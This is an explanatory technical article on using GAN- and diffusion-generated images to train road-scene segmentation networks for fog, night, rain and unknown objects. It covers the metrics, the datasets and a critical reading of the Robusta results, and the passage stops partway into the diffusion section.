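# Generated training data for safety-critical perception and how well it transfers to real conditions

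## Semantic segmentation, the conditions that break it, and how failure is measured

A self-driving car relies on a perception module, usually a neural network that turns each camera image into a description of the scene for the planning software. Engineers train these networks on hand-labelled photographs, most of which show ordinary scenes in good light. Accuracy therefore falls at night, in heavy weather, when noise or blur damages the image, and when the road contains a kind of object missing from the training labels. One remedy is to produce the missing images and their labels with a generative model, a network that has learned from examples to make realistic pictures. Generated data differ from simulated data, which a graphics engine renders with exact labels, and from hand-written augmentation, which applies fixed operations such as blur or a fog overlay to existing photographs. Engineers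 generate the images before deployment, so the network in the vehicle needs no extra computation. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from road scenes and from one task, semantic segmentation.

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, car or person, to every pixel of an image. The network takes in three colour values per pixel and outputs one score per class for each pixel. A softmax then turns those scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The most probable class becomes the pixel's label, and its probability serves as the network's confidence in that label. The grid of all the labels is the label map. With 19 classes, a two-megapixel road image gets about two million labels, each chosen from those 19. The list of classes usually has no entry for "none of these", so a cow on the road also gets one of the 19 labels.

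### Why labelled images of bad conditions are scarce

During training, the network labels a photograph, a loss function measures how far its labels differ from a hand-drawn label map, and an optimiser adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) describes how such maps were made for a dataset that is still the standard starting point for road segmentation. Annotators outlined the objects in 5,000 street images from Germany and neighbouring countries, which took more than an hour and a half per image including quality control, or over 7,500 hours in all. The labels were fairly consistent, with two people agreeing on 96 percent of the pixels when they labelled the same 30 images. The team deliberately left out heavy rain and snow because they believed such conditions needed their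 own techniques and datasets.

*ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) contains 4,006 photographs from Swiss roads, split almost evenly between fog, night, rain and snow. Labelling took 3.3 hours per image. Much of a dark or snowed-in photograph is unreadable even to a person, so the annotators worked in two passes. They first labelled what they could from the photograph alone, then corrected and completed the labels using the surrounding video and a photograph of the same place in clear daylight. To get the daylight photographs, the team drove every route twice and matched the two recordings by GPS. They wanted a demanding test, so they put 2,000 of the images in the test set and only 1,600 in the training set, 400 for each condition.

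Existing datasets contain few images of bad weather. Sakaridis and colleagues checked by hand the 10,000 segmentation images of BDD100K, a large driving dataset. They found 1,346 that showed any of the four conditions, 23 of them foggy, and judged the labels unreliable. Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025) add in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* that collecting such data is unsafe and expensive. Unknown objects are even harder to photograph. Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* that cameras seldom capture one on a real road unless somebody has put it there.

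### Corrupted images, changed conditions and unknown objects

Image corruption is damage to the picture, such as sensor noise, blur or compression artefacts. Kamann and Rother (2020), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models with Respect to Common Corruptions*, trace it to lens flaws and to the effects of light, weather, temperature and motion on a camera's optics and electronics. They trained networks on clean images and tested them on almost 400,000 algorithmically corrupted ones. The networks performed fairly well on images with noise and blur but badly on those with digital artefacts and artificial weather. Choosing a network by its score on clean images can be risky, because the Dense Prediction Cell, a component tuned for maximum clean accuracy, made the network markedly worse on corrupted images.

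Under covariate shift, the classes stay the same but the scene looks different from the training images, even if the image has no technical flaws. Fog, night and driving in another country are the usual examples. The effect appears even within Cityscapes, which contains no bad weather. Cordts and colleagues found that a network scored 3.8 points better on images from the end of the year than on the whole test set, and 4.5 points better on images from cold days. They attributed this to the softer light under autumn clouds.

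Stronger shifts lower the scores of particular classes. When Sakaridis and colleagues trained a separate network for each condition, road and sidewalk scored lowest in snow, which covers both. Buildings, vegetation, traffic signs and sky scored lowest at night, when they are often unlit. People, riders and bicycles scored lowest in fog, probably because small distant shapes lose their contrast first. Weather is a borderline case between corruption and covariate shift. Standard sets of corruptions include artificial fog and snow, but real weather belongs under covariate shift because it also changes surfaces, traffic and light.

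An unknown object, also called an out-of-distribution object or an anomaly, is one whose class is absent from the training labels. The network should still find the correct label for a pedestrian in fog, but it has no correct label for an unknown object such as a fallen mattress. The best available outcome in that case is low confidence or a separate alarm, so that the planning software can slow the car down.

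Aleatoric uncertainty arises when noise or darkness has removed information from the image, which more training data cannot restore. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the network has learned, which suitable data could close. *Learning to generate training datasets for robust semantic segmentation* (Hariat, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) classes corruption, rain and fog as aleatoric and unknown objects as epistemic, but a network trained without night scenes also has epistemic uncertainty about them.

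### Accuracy: mean intersection over union

The standard measure of segmentation accuracy is mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For one class,

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of pixels of that class that the network labelled correctly, $FN$ the number it missed, and $FP$ the number of other pixels that it wrongly gave to the class. Suppose a network gets 80 car pixels right, misses 10 and labels 10 others as car by mistake. Its IoU for cars is 80/(80+10+10) = 0.80. If for poles it gets 5 right, misses 3 and adds 2 false ones, the IoU is 5/(5+3+2) = 0.50. The mIoU is the plain average over the classes, here 0.65. Papers usually print it as a percentage and give differences in points.

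Averaging over classes gives small classes the same weight as large ones. A simple count of correct pixels in the same example would give 85 of 98, about 87 percent, and hide the poor result on poles. Within a class, larger objects still count for more. A near pedestrian covers far more pixels than a distant child, so Cordts and colleagues proposed a second score that adjusts for each object's size. A low IoU for the person class can mean that the network missed people or labeled people where there were none, and these errors have very different consequences for a driver.

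Published overall scores can also differ solely because of how they are calculated. Cordts and colleagues add up the pixel counts over the whole test set before dividing, and ACDC's overall score follows the same practice, so it is not the average of the scores for fog, night, rain and snow. *LiDSeg* (Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues, 2026) lists HRNet at 75.0 with the pixels pooled and 73.5 as an average of the four conditions.

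### Confidence: expected calibration error

A network is well calibrated if, among all the pixels to which it assigns 90 percent confidence, about 90 percent are right. Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures the departure from this. One sorts the pixels into bins $b$ by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the pixels:

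$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\,\bigr|.$$

If a network gives every pixel a confidence of 0.95 and labels 70 percent of them correctly, its ECE is 0.25. Planning software that accepts any "road" label with confidence above 0.9 would then steer onto surfaces that are quite often not road. Because the formula takes absolute values, an underconfident network can have the same ECE as an overconfident one, but it would cause unnecessary braking instead.

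Accuracy can fall sharply with little change in calibration. Hariat and colleagues trained DeepLabv3+, a widely used network, on clear images and then tested it on images with algorithmic rain. The rain cut its mIoU from 76.5 to 59.0 but raised its ECE only from 13.0 to 14.0 percent. Under a broad set of artificial corruptions, the mIoU fell to 40.9 and the ECE rose to 22.4 percent, so the network's confidence became a less reliable guide to its accuracy as it made more mistakes.

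Results on real photographs give no more reason to trust softmax probabilities. Sakaridis and colleagues used a variant of IoU that rewards low confidence in regions annotators could not read without help and high confidence elsewhere. DeepLabv3+ scored 67.8 with its own probabilities as the confidence, and 70.0 when they set the confidence to 100 percent everywhere.

### Alarms: AUROC, AUPR and the false-positive rate at 95 percent recall

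To detect unknown objects, a system gives every pixel an anomaly score and raises an alarm wherever the score passes a threshold. The simplest score measures how unsure the system is of the pixel's class. Lowering the threshold catches more unknown objects but produces more false alarms. The three usual measures summarise this trade-off in different ways.

AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the share of unknown-object pixels detected against the share of ordinary pixels wrongly flagged, as the score threshold varies. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unknown-object pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A value of 1 is perfect, and a value near 0.5 is about what random scoring would give.

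AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to unknown objects, and recall is the share of unknown-object pixels that the system flags. A random score gets an AUPR equal to the proportion of unknown pixels in the data, often one percent or less. A low AUPR means most flagged pixels are false alarms, and a car that acted on them would keep stopping on an empty road.

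The false-positive rate at 95 percent recall (FPR95) is the share of ordinary pixels wrongly flagged as unknown when the threshold is set to catch 95 percent of the unknown pixels. Lower is better. If it is high, the engineer has to accept constant false alarms or raise the threshold and miss real obstacles.

These measures can give very different impressions of one detector. For the low-confidence method on StreetHazards, a simulated test set, Hariat and colleagues report a respectable AUROC of 86.6 percent, but an AUPR of 6.9 percent and an FPR95 of 35.7 percent. If one percent of the pixels in a million-pixel image belong to unknown objects, a detector with that FPR95 catches 9,500 of the 10,000 unknown pixels at 95 percent recall, but also flags about 353,000 ordinary ones. Fewer than 3 in 100 flagged pixels then belong to unknown objects. AUROC does not show this problem, which arises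 because ordinary pixels are so numerous that even a modest error rate among them produces far more false detections than correct ones.

All three metrics count pixels, so one cow close to the camera can affect the score more than ten distant bricks. Some benchmarks therefore add component-level scores, which measure how well the flagged regions match each object.

### Which test sets are real

A perturbation, such as fog or a stray animal, can enter a test set in three ways. In a real test set, a camera recorded it. In an overlaid one, an algorithm added it to an ordinary photograph. In a simulated one, a graphics engine rendered it along with the rest of the scene.

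| Test set | Perturbation | Contents | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | None; real clear-weather photographs | 19 classes; 2,975 training, 500 validation and 1,525 test images | Cordts and colleagues |
| Cityscapes-C | Overlaid | Cityscapes validation images with noise, blur, compression, artificial snow, frost and fog, at several strengths | Hariat and colleagues |
| Rainy Cityscapes | Overlaid | Cityscapes images with added rain | Hariat and colleagues |
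| Foggy Cityscapes | Overlaid | Cityscapes images with added fog at three densities | Leta and colleagues |
| ACDC | Real | 4,006 Swiss images of fog, night, rain and snow | Sakaridis and colleagues |
| Indian Driving Dataset | Real | Road scenes from India, to test a change of country | Loiseau and colleagues |
| StreetHazards | Simulated | 5,125 training and 1,500 test images; 13 known and 250 unknown classes | Hariat and colleagues |
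| BDD-Anomaly | Real | 6,688 training and 361 test images; 17 known and 2 unknown classes | Hariat and colleagues |
| RoadAnomaly | Real | 100 test images of unusual hazards such as giraffes, cattle and boats | Hariat and colleagues |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan | Real | Benchmark for detecting unknown objects on roads | Loiseau and colleagues |

Overlays are popular because they leave the scene unchanged, so the original label map remains valid and every degraded image has an exactly matching clear one. Leta and colleagues call such pairs nearly impossible to record in traffic. Foggy Cityscapes follows a physical model in which light from an object at distance $d$ is weakened by a factor $e^{-\beta d}$ before it reaches the camera. At the highest density, with $\beta = 0.02$ per metre, about 37 percent of the light from an object 50 metres away gets through. The model does not simulate wet roads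 or drivers switching on their headlights. Tests in real weather are needed to show whether a network that does better on overlaid weather also does better there.

Real datasets can also be narrow. ACDC comes from one country and one camera model. BDD-Anomaly has only two unknown classes, which are unknown only because its training labels omit them. The 100-image RoadAnomaly set appears to be part of SegmentMeIfYouCan, so good results on both should not count as two independent confirmations.

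### How far a current network falls

Shapiro and colleagues recently evaluated their network, REIN, on real images. REIN trains small adapters inside a frozen, pretrained vision model of about 300 million parameters. They trained it on Cityscapes and then on ACDC's clear daytime photographs, and tested it on ACDC's validation images. It scored 78.6 mIoU in clear conditions, 83.5 in fog, 78.7 in rain, 77.0 in snow and 57.8 at night.

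Nearly the whole loss, about 21 points, is at night. The training images came from the same recording campaign as the test images, which removes most of the effect of a new camera or country and leaves weather and light. The higher score in fog than in clear weather is surely not evidence that fog helps, because the scenes differ, there are only about 100 validation images per condition, and a few well or badly labelled trucks can move a class average. The pattern across conditions was very different in 2021, when Sakaridis and colleagues tested a DeepLabv3+ trained only on Cityscapes, which scored 45.7 in fog, 50.0 in rain, 42.0 in snow and 25.0 at night. Night was the worst condition in both experiments, but they differ in training data and test split, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

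Labelled images of the real conditions close only part of the gap. When Shapiro and colleagues added ACDC's real adverse images to the training data, the night score rose from 57.8 to 62.1. Some of the remaining gap is presumably aleatoric, caused by detail that the camera never recorded. But ACDC has only 400 night images for training, and a larger collection might do better. In this set-up, generated images that perfectly imitated ACDC's night images could hardly have added more than four or five points.

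Fog and snow can still cause errors in large pretrained models. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ICM*, adapted DINOv3, a backbone pretrained on web-scale image collections, using unlabelled bad-weather images. Their baseline confused sky with road in both conditions. Their own method reduced the confusion and reached 75.7 mIoU on the ACDC test set, but they suspect it is less effective in severe night conditions.

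Networks small enough to run with little computation in a vehicle tend to score lower in fog, at least when the fog is overlaid. Leta and colleagues compared scores on clear Cityscapes with those at the highest density of Foggy Cityscapes. Mask2Former, with 107 million parameters, fell from 83.5 to 70.8. DDRNet, which has under 6 million and processes 350 frames a second on an embedded computer, fell from 77.8 to 56.1. Size does not fully explain the losses, since SegFormer, with 64 million parameters, fell from 81.0 to 62.3, more than some of the small networks did. But all four small real-time networks in the comparison scored below 60 in dense fog, and these have the least room for extra computation on the road.

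## Rendering images from altered label maps with conditional GANs

A segmentation network turns an image into a label map, and a label-to-image generator does the reverse. To make a new training example, an engineer edits an existing label map, for instance by adding a cyclist to an empty lane, and runs the generator on the result. The edited map then serves as the label map of the new image, so nobody has to annotate it. Pasting a cyclist into a photograph would require a carefully cut-out picture of one, but with this method a shape is enough because the generator fills in the texture and blends the edges.

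A label map records that a region is a car but not its colour or the light falling on it, so many different images fit the same map and the generator has to fill in the rest. It learns how to do this only from its training photographs. Cityscapes contains no heavy rain or snow, so with a generator trained only on Cityscapes, editing the label map can put a cyclist in an unusual place but cannot produce a snowstorm. The edited map is a correct label for the new image only if the generator draws a cyclist where the map has one, which turned out to be difficult.

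### The conditional GAN and its losses

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator makes images, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image is a real photograph. In a conditional GAN both also receive an input that the image has to match, here the label map. The discriminator can therefore reject a realistic street scene that has no cyclist where the map requires one. The loss is

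$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cGAN}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\bigl[\log D(x \mid y)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\bigl[\log\bigl(1 - D(G(z \mid y))\bigr)\bigr],$$

where $y$ is the label map, $x$ the photograph that belongs to it, $z$ a random vector that lets one map produce different images, $G$ the generator and $D$ the discriminator. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this quantity and the generator to lower it. If the discriminator gives a photograph 0.9 and a generated image 0.2, the sum is log 0.9 + log 0.8, or about −0.33. If the generator improves until its image also gets 0.5, the sum drops to about −0.80.

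This loss alone gives the generator little guidance, since any convincing image that fits the map satisfies it. Designers therefore add terms that compare the generated image with the photograph. One such term, the L1 loss, sums the absolute pixel differences between the two. It constrains colours and layout but measures texture poorly, because natural-looking foliage gets a large penalty if its leaves are two pixels out of place.

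The other two terms compare features instead of pixels. Both have the form

$$\sum_i \frac{1}{N_i}\,\bigl\| F^{(i)}(x) - F^{(i)}(G(z \mid y)) \bigr\|_1,$$

where $F^{(i)}$ is the output of the $i$-th layer of some network and $N_i$ the number of values in it. In the feature-matching loss, that network is the discriminator. In the perceptual loss, it is VGG, a classifier pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The perceptual loss thus brings in knowledge of natural images from outside the road dataset.

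### Two measures of a generated image

The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. A pretrained classifier called Inception-v3 turns every image into a vector of features. FID then treats each set of vectors as a Gaussian cloud and computes the distance between the clouds:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\bigr),$$

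where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the real ($r$) and generated ($g$) features. Lower is better. FID takes no account of the label maps, so a set of beautiful streets in which every object is in the wrong place could still get a good value.

To check that generated images match their labels, researchers run a segmentation network trained on photographs on the images and compute the mIoU between its output and the label maps given to the generator. A generator can have a better FID than another but a worse mIoU. *Semantic Image Synthesis with Spatially-Adaptive Normalization* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2019) compared its generator on Cityscapes with SIMS, an older method that assembles images from pieces of real photographs. SIMS had the better FID, 49.7 against 71.8, but a much worse mIoU, 47.2 against 62.3, because the stored pieces often did not match the shapes in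 the map. For training data, the worse mIoU is the more serious problem, since every mismatch becomes a wrong label.

A high mIoU does not always mean that generated images make good training data either. Hariat and colleagues point out that the network used for this test scores only 66.4 on the real Cityscapes validation photographs, while images from the best generators score around 70. The generated scenes are easier to segment than the real ones, presumably because the generator draws a typical version of each class and leaves out the unusual versions that safety-critical training data should contain.

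These measures show how much each loss contributes. When Park and colleagues removed the perceptual loss, the mIoU on Cityscapes fell from 62.3 to 57.4. Removing feature matching instead lowered it by 0.1 points on Cityscapes and by 2 points on COCO-Stuff, which is far more varied. Hariat and colleagues found that cutting the weight of the perceptual loss a hundredfold lowered their own generator's mIoU from 70.8 to 65.9. They believe that small datasets such as Cityscapes particularly need the outside guidance this loss provides.

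The perceptual loss is not essential, though. *You Only Need Adversarial Supervision for Semantic Image Synthesis* (2020) introduced OASIS, a generator trained without it. Its discriminator is a segmentation network that learns from the label maps, so the generator gets feedback on each region instead of one score for the whole image. In the comparison by Hariat and colleagues, OASIS reached an mIoU of 69.3, seven points higher than the generator of Park and colleagues. The perceptual loss seems to make up for a weak discriminator.

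### Spatially adaptive normalisation

Most image generators normalise their activations after each convolution, subtracting each channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This stabilises training but can erase the label map. For example, a convolution might turn a map that is all sky into the value 3 everywhere and a map that is all grass into 7 everywhere. Subtracting the mean turns both into 0 everywhere, so later layers receive the same input for sky and grass. Park and colleagues demonstrated the effect on pix2pixHD, then the leading generator, which produced identical images from two different uniform maps. Real label maps consist largely of uniform regions, so the same problem affects them in a milder form.

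Their solution, SPADE, brings the label map back in after the normalisation. For image $n$, channel $c$, row $h$ and column $w$, the output of the layer is

$$\gamma_{c,h,w}(y)\,\frac{a_{n,c,h,w} - \mu_c}{\sigma_c} + \beta_{c,h,w}(y),$$

where $a$ is the activation and $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of its channel. A small two-layer convolutional network computes the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ from the label map, resized to fit the layer. In the example above, the normalised activation is still 0 for both maps, but the shift might be 0.8 for sky and −0.3 for grass, so the difference survives. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), a survey, describes SPADE as a generalisation of two older layers, batch normalisation and AdaIN. In those layers the scale and shift are the same at every position in the image.

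The cleanest evidence for SPADE comes from an experiment in which Park and colleagues added it to an improved version of pix2pixHD and changed little else. The mIoU on Cityscapes rose from 58.8 to 62.2. Feeding the label map into every layer as extra channels, the obvious alternative, gave 57.1. The improvement on Cityscapes is harder to see by eye. Human judges preferred the SPADE generator to the original pix2pixHD in only 54 percent of comparisons there, compared with 87 percent on COCO-Stuff.

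Two later papers dispute the reason for the success. *Rethinking Spatially-Adaptive Normalization* (2020) found that the scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ hardly vary within a region of one class, because the small network that computes them covers only a few pixels around each point. *Efficient Semantic Image Synthesis via Class-Adaptive Normalization* (2020) also credits the class information rather than the dependence on position. Neighbouring labels still seem to help somewhat, since the mIoU on Cityscapes fell from 62.3 to 59.9 when Park and colleagues shrank the convolutions to a single pixel, so that the scale and shift depended only on that pixel's own class.

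Both accounts suggest that SPADE should suit edited maps, because a pasted traffic sign receives the scale and shift of its class wherever it is placed. But the scale and shift are applied to activations that still depend on the sign's surroundings.

### Moving signs and cyclists around the map

Hariat and colleagues designed their system, Robusta, for edited label maps. They released it in 2023 and published it at a computer vision conference in 2024. It is a good example of the conditional-GAN approach, which researchers used for this purpose before diffusion models.

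The editing starts with the masks of objects in the existing label maps: traffic signs with their poles, traffic lights with their poles, and motorcycles or bicycles with their riders. Each mask is a grid as large as the image, with the object's classes in the right pixels and 0 everywhere else. Hariat and colleagues shift the masks to new positions and combine each one with a label map from the dataset:

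$$y_i^{\mathrm{mix}} = \bigl[\,y_j^{\mathrm{OI}} = 0\,\bigr] \cdot y_i + y_j^{\mathrm{OI}}.$$

Here $y_i$ is the original map, $y_j^{\mathrm{OI}}$ is the shifted object mask, and the bracket equals 1 where the mask is empty and 0 where it contains the object. If a row of the original map is 1, 1, 1, 3 and the same row of the mask is 0, 7, 7, 0, the result is 1, 7, 7, 3. The generator renders an image from this new map, and the two together form a training example.

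Hariat and colleagues make one edited version of each original label map, which adds 2,975 generated pairs to the 2,975 Cityscapes training pairs. They call the new set Corrupted-CS. Corrupted-CS alters the layout of the scene, unlike the similarly named Cityscapes-C, which contains ordinary layouts with damaged pixels.

Random shifts produce strange scenes, such as a sign standing in the middle of a lane. Hariat and colleagues defend these scenes as stand-ins for rare events, and suggest that a car floating in the air might have something in common with a crash. A more convincing reason to use them is that segmentation networks rely heavily on context. Franchi, Belkhir and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Segmentation with Superpixel-Mix*, replaced the roads in the Cityscapes validation images with textures such as sand, water and grass. The mIoU of an ordinary DeepLabv3+ on the other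 classes fell from 76.5 to 54.5, although the objects themselves were unchanged. Training on cyclists in unlikely places should make a network less dependent on the road beneath them to identify them.

### Robusta's two generators

Older generators rendered edited label maps poorly, with smeared or unnatural textures around the added objects. Hariat and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. A generator trained on Cityscapes learns from fewer than 3,000 layouts, and in nearly all of them a sign stands on a pole at the side of the road. Each convolution combines a region with its neighbours, so a sign surrounded by asphalt produces activations that never occurred in training, and later layers have not learned to turn them into a coherent image.

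Robusta divides the work between two generators in sequence. The coarse generator builds on pix2pixHD and has two branches that receive the same label map:

- A convolutional branch encodes the map from local patterns.
- A transformer branch uses SegFormer, a network originally designed for segmentation. Its attention layers let each part of the map draw on every other part, so it captures more of the overall context.

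A projection layer resizes the transformer's output to match the convolutional branch's internal representation, and the generator joins the two. SPADE layers then restore the spatial detail of the label map before the decoder produces the image. The training loss is the conditional GAN loss plus weighted L1, feature-matching and perceptual losses.

The fine generator takes the coarse image and improves its texture. It is a U-Net, a convolutional network with direct connections between its early and late layers, and it uses SPADE in place of batch normalisation. Hariat and colleagues trained the coarse generator first, froze its weights, and then trained the fine one. For the fine generator, they dropped the L1 loss and replaced the logarithms in the adversarial loss with squared errors. Fourier analysis of 500 validation scenes showed that the fine generator's images were closer to the real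 photographs than the coarse images were, including at the high frequencies that carry fine texture.

On unedited Cityscapes maps, the baseline architecture had an mIoU of 57.4. Adding only the transformer branch raised it to 68.8, only SPADE layers in the coarse generator to 64.4, and only the fine generator to 60.9. The complete system reached 70.8. The gains overlap considerably, since the complete system still scored 67.5 without the transformer.

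Hariat and colleagues also tried LabelMix, a technique from OASIS that mixes images during the generator's training. It improved the FID from 47.1 to 44.4 but lowered the mIoU to 67.3. They left it out, which makes sense for a generator whose images will be used as training data.

### Three tests on edited maps

To find out how well generators cope with altered inputs, Hariat and colleagues edited the Cityscapes validation maps in three ways. In the first test they added known objects, as in the mixing rule above. In the second they added the shapes of bears, deer, cows and rocks. These have no class in Cityscapes, so the pixels carry the label for a person, and the generator has to fill the outline of a cow with the texture of a human. (The same trick later supplied examples for training detectors of unknown objects.)

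The third test enlarges objects by morphological dilation. The editor ranks the classes, with traffic signs at the top, followed by traffic lights, people and cars. Each pixel then takes the highest-ranked class within a small window around it, so signs and people spread into their surroundings. A larger window distorts the label map more.

The table lists each generator's FID, then its mIoU. The figures for unedited maps come from a separate comparison by Hariat and colleagues.

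| Generator | Unedited maps | Known objects added | Unknown shapes added | Objects enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPADE | 71.8 / 62.3 | 77.4 / 42.7 | 91.8 / 59.2 | 61.8 / 59.6 |
| OASIS | 47.7 / 69.3 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 90.0 / 62.0 | 51.9 / 62.9 |
| Robusta, coarse only | 56.3 / 68.8 | 76.5 / 42.0 | 84.7 / 60.4 | 53.6 / 58.1 |
| Robusta, complete | 47.1 / 70.8 | 75.3 / 43.3 | 79.5 / 62.8 | 50.6 / 63.4 |

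The complete Robusta scores best in every column. When the editor adds known objects, the mIoU of both OASIS and Robusta drops by 27.5 points, so Robusta keeps its small lead but is no more robust to this change. Its clearest advantage is in FID with unknown shapes, where it beats OASIS by more than ten points.

The table also gives little evidence that the system's robustness comes from the transformer. Hariat and colleagues cite the robustness of transformers in other tasks and the gains from the transformer branch, but they measured those gains on unedited maps. On edited maps, the coarse generator, which contains the transformer, has a lower mIoU than OASIS in two of the three tests and nearly the same mIoU in the third. Robusta outperforms OASIS only with the fine generator.

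The FID and mIoU scores both call for some caution. The SPADE generator's FID is better on enlarged objects than on unedited maps, which seems unlikely to be a real effect. Its unedited figures are identical to those that Park and colleagues published, so the columns may not be strictly comparable. The mIoU combines the generator's errors with those of the segmentation network that scores the images. That network was trained on ordinary streets, so it could mislabel a perfectly drawn sign in the middle of the road and lower the generator's score.

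### What the generated images add to segmentation

Hariat and colleagues then trained DeepLabv3+ on Cityscapes together with Corrupted-CS. The next table compares the result with those of methods from two other families. Deep Ensembles averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. BatchEnsemble and LP-BNN approximate it with less computation. All three still need several network passes for each image on the road. CutMix and Superpixel-mix alter only the training images and use no generator. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another. Superpixel-mix, from Franchi and colleagues, exchanges small patches of similar neighbouring pixels, so the cuts tend to follow the edges of objects. All figures are mIoU except those in the last column.

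| Method | Clean | Rainy | Foggy | Cityscapes-C | Calibration error on Cityscapes-C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76.51 | 58.98 | 69.89 | 40.85 | 22.42 |
| Robusta images added | 78.41 | 62.31 | 72.01 | 43.49 | 24.97 |
| Deep Ensembles | 77.48 | 59.52 | 71.43 | 43.40 | 19.12 |
| BatchEnsemble | 77.99 | 60.29 | 72.19 | 40.93 | 22.70 |
| LP-BNN | 77.39 | 60.71 | 72.39 | 43.47 | 20.85 |
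| CutMix | 78.37 | 61.86 | 73.57 | 39.16 | 30.64 |
| Superpixel-mix | 78.99 | 61.87 | 74.39 | 42.58 | 23.38 |

Accuracy rises by 1.9 to 3.3 points on all four test sets. These gains don't show transfer to real weather, because the rain, fog and corruptions are all algorithmic overlays. The generated images contain no bad weather, so any benefit in rain or fog must come indirectly, from greater variety in layout and texture.

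The generated data make the network somewhat more accurate overall but only slightly more robust to the perturbations. Accuracy improves by 1.9 points on clean images and by 2.1 in fog, so the network still loses 6.4 points to fog, compared with 6.6 without the generated data. The loss shrinks most in rain, from 17.5 points to 16.1. On Cityscapes-C it is still 34.9 points.

LP-BNN and BatchEnsemble outperformed Robusta in fog by 0.4 and 0.2 points, respectively. Robusta's 0.02 lead over LP-BNN on Cityscapes-C is too small to be meaningful, particularly as the published results don't include the spread between training runs.

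Calibration is a more serious concern. Training on the generated images slightly reduced the calibration error on the clean, rainy and foggy sets, but raised it from 22.42 to 24.97 percent on Cityscapes-C, even though accuracy there improved. CutMix and Superpixel-mix also raised this error, while Deep Ensembles and LP-BNN lowered it. Planning software that relies on a confidence threshold could lose more from the poorer calibration than it gains from a 2.6-point improvement in mIoU.

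The comparison with the two mixing methods does not clearly favor the generator. Superpixel-mix beats Robusta by 0.6 points on clean images and 2.4 in fog, and trails it by less than a point on the other two sets. Superpixel-mix also needs no adversarial training and no second network to generate images. Robusta can do things that mixing cannot, such as filling an arbitrary outline with texture, but these accuracy figures give little reason to prefer it for ordinary segmentation.

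### How much of the gain comes from the generator

The baseline and Robusta's network probably differ in more than their training data. Hariat and colleagues state in the main text that the training procedure stayed the same, but an appendix describes a teacher-student scheme for training on generated images. The student network learns from images and their label maps as usual. The teacher is a second copy of the network whose weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. It predicts labels for the training images, called pseudo-labels, and the student also learns to match them. The scheme is sensible because it can reduce the harm when the generator draws something other than what the label map specifies.

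The baseline was almost certainly trained without a teacher. Its scores and calibration errors exactly match those that Franchi and colleagues published two years earlier for a baseline which they describe as trained with plain supervision, and the two teams share several members. The rise from 76.5 to 78.4 therefore combines the effects of the generated images and the teacher, and there is no run with a teacher on real images alone to separate them. Franchi and colleagues also used a teacher with Superpixel-mix, which cuts and pastes parts of images, and scored 79.0, so a gain of this size is possible without generated images.

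A fairer test of the generated images is the comparison between generators, because Hariat and colleagues describe the same training scheme for all of them:

| Training data | Generator | mIoU on real Cityscapes images |
|---|---|---|
| Real | None | 76.5 |
| Real and generated | SPADE | 76.0 |
| Real and generated | OASIS | 77.1 |
| Real and generated | Robusta | 78.4 |
| Generated only | Robusta | 41.7 |

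The choice of generator makes a difference of 2.4 points. With images from SPADE, the network did slightly worse than the baseline, even though it had twice as many training examples and a teacher. Poor images can evidently cancel any benefit from the extra layouts. The ranking also matches the FID ranking on edited maps with known objects, although the differences there were tiny (77.4, 76.9 and 75.3). SPADE was ahead of OASIS by mIoU in that test, so neither measure reliably predicts which generator will supply the better training data.

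A network trained only on Robusta's images scored 41.7. Hariat and colleagues compare this with roughly 31 for a network trained on simulated data from the game *Grand Theft Auto V*. The comparison favors Robusta, because it was trained on Cityscapes images and the game was not designed to resemble them.

A network trained on real photographs scores 70.8 on Robusta's images of unedited maps, but one trained on Robusta's images of edited maps scores only 41.7 on real photographs. The two scores are not strictly comparable because the networks and the maps differ. Still, the generated scenes seem to contain the features a network uses to recognise each class but lack much of the variety of real streets. In this experiment, the generated images were useful only as a supplement to real ones.

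## Changing weather, light and place with diffusion models

Conditional GANs trained on Cityscapes cannot produce a snowstorm, because the dataset contains none. Text-to-image diffusion models are trained on far larger collections, which *SynDiff-AD* (Goel, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) puts at over five billion captioned pictures. These include blizzards, fog and unlit streets, so an engineer can request such conditions in words even if the road dataset contains none. Most work on road scenes builds on one openly available model, Stable Diffusion.

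### How a diffusion model makes an image

Training starts by mixing an image with random noise:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $x_0$ is the image, $\epsilon$ the noise and $t$ the noise level. As $t$ rises, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so less and less of the image remains. The network receives the noisy image, the noise level and a caption $c$, and has to predict the noise. Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FrozenDrive*, use the standard loss for this, the squared error of the prediction:

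$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\bigr\|^2 .$$

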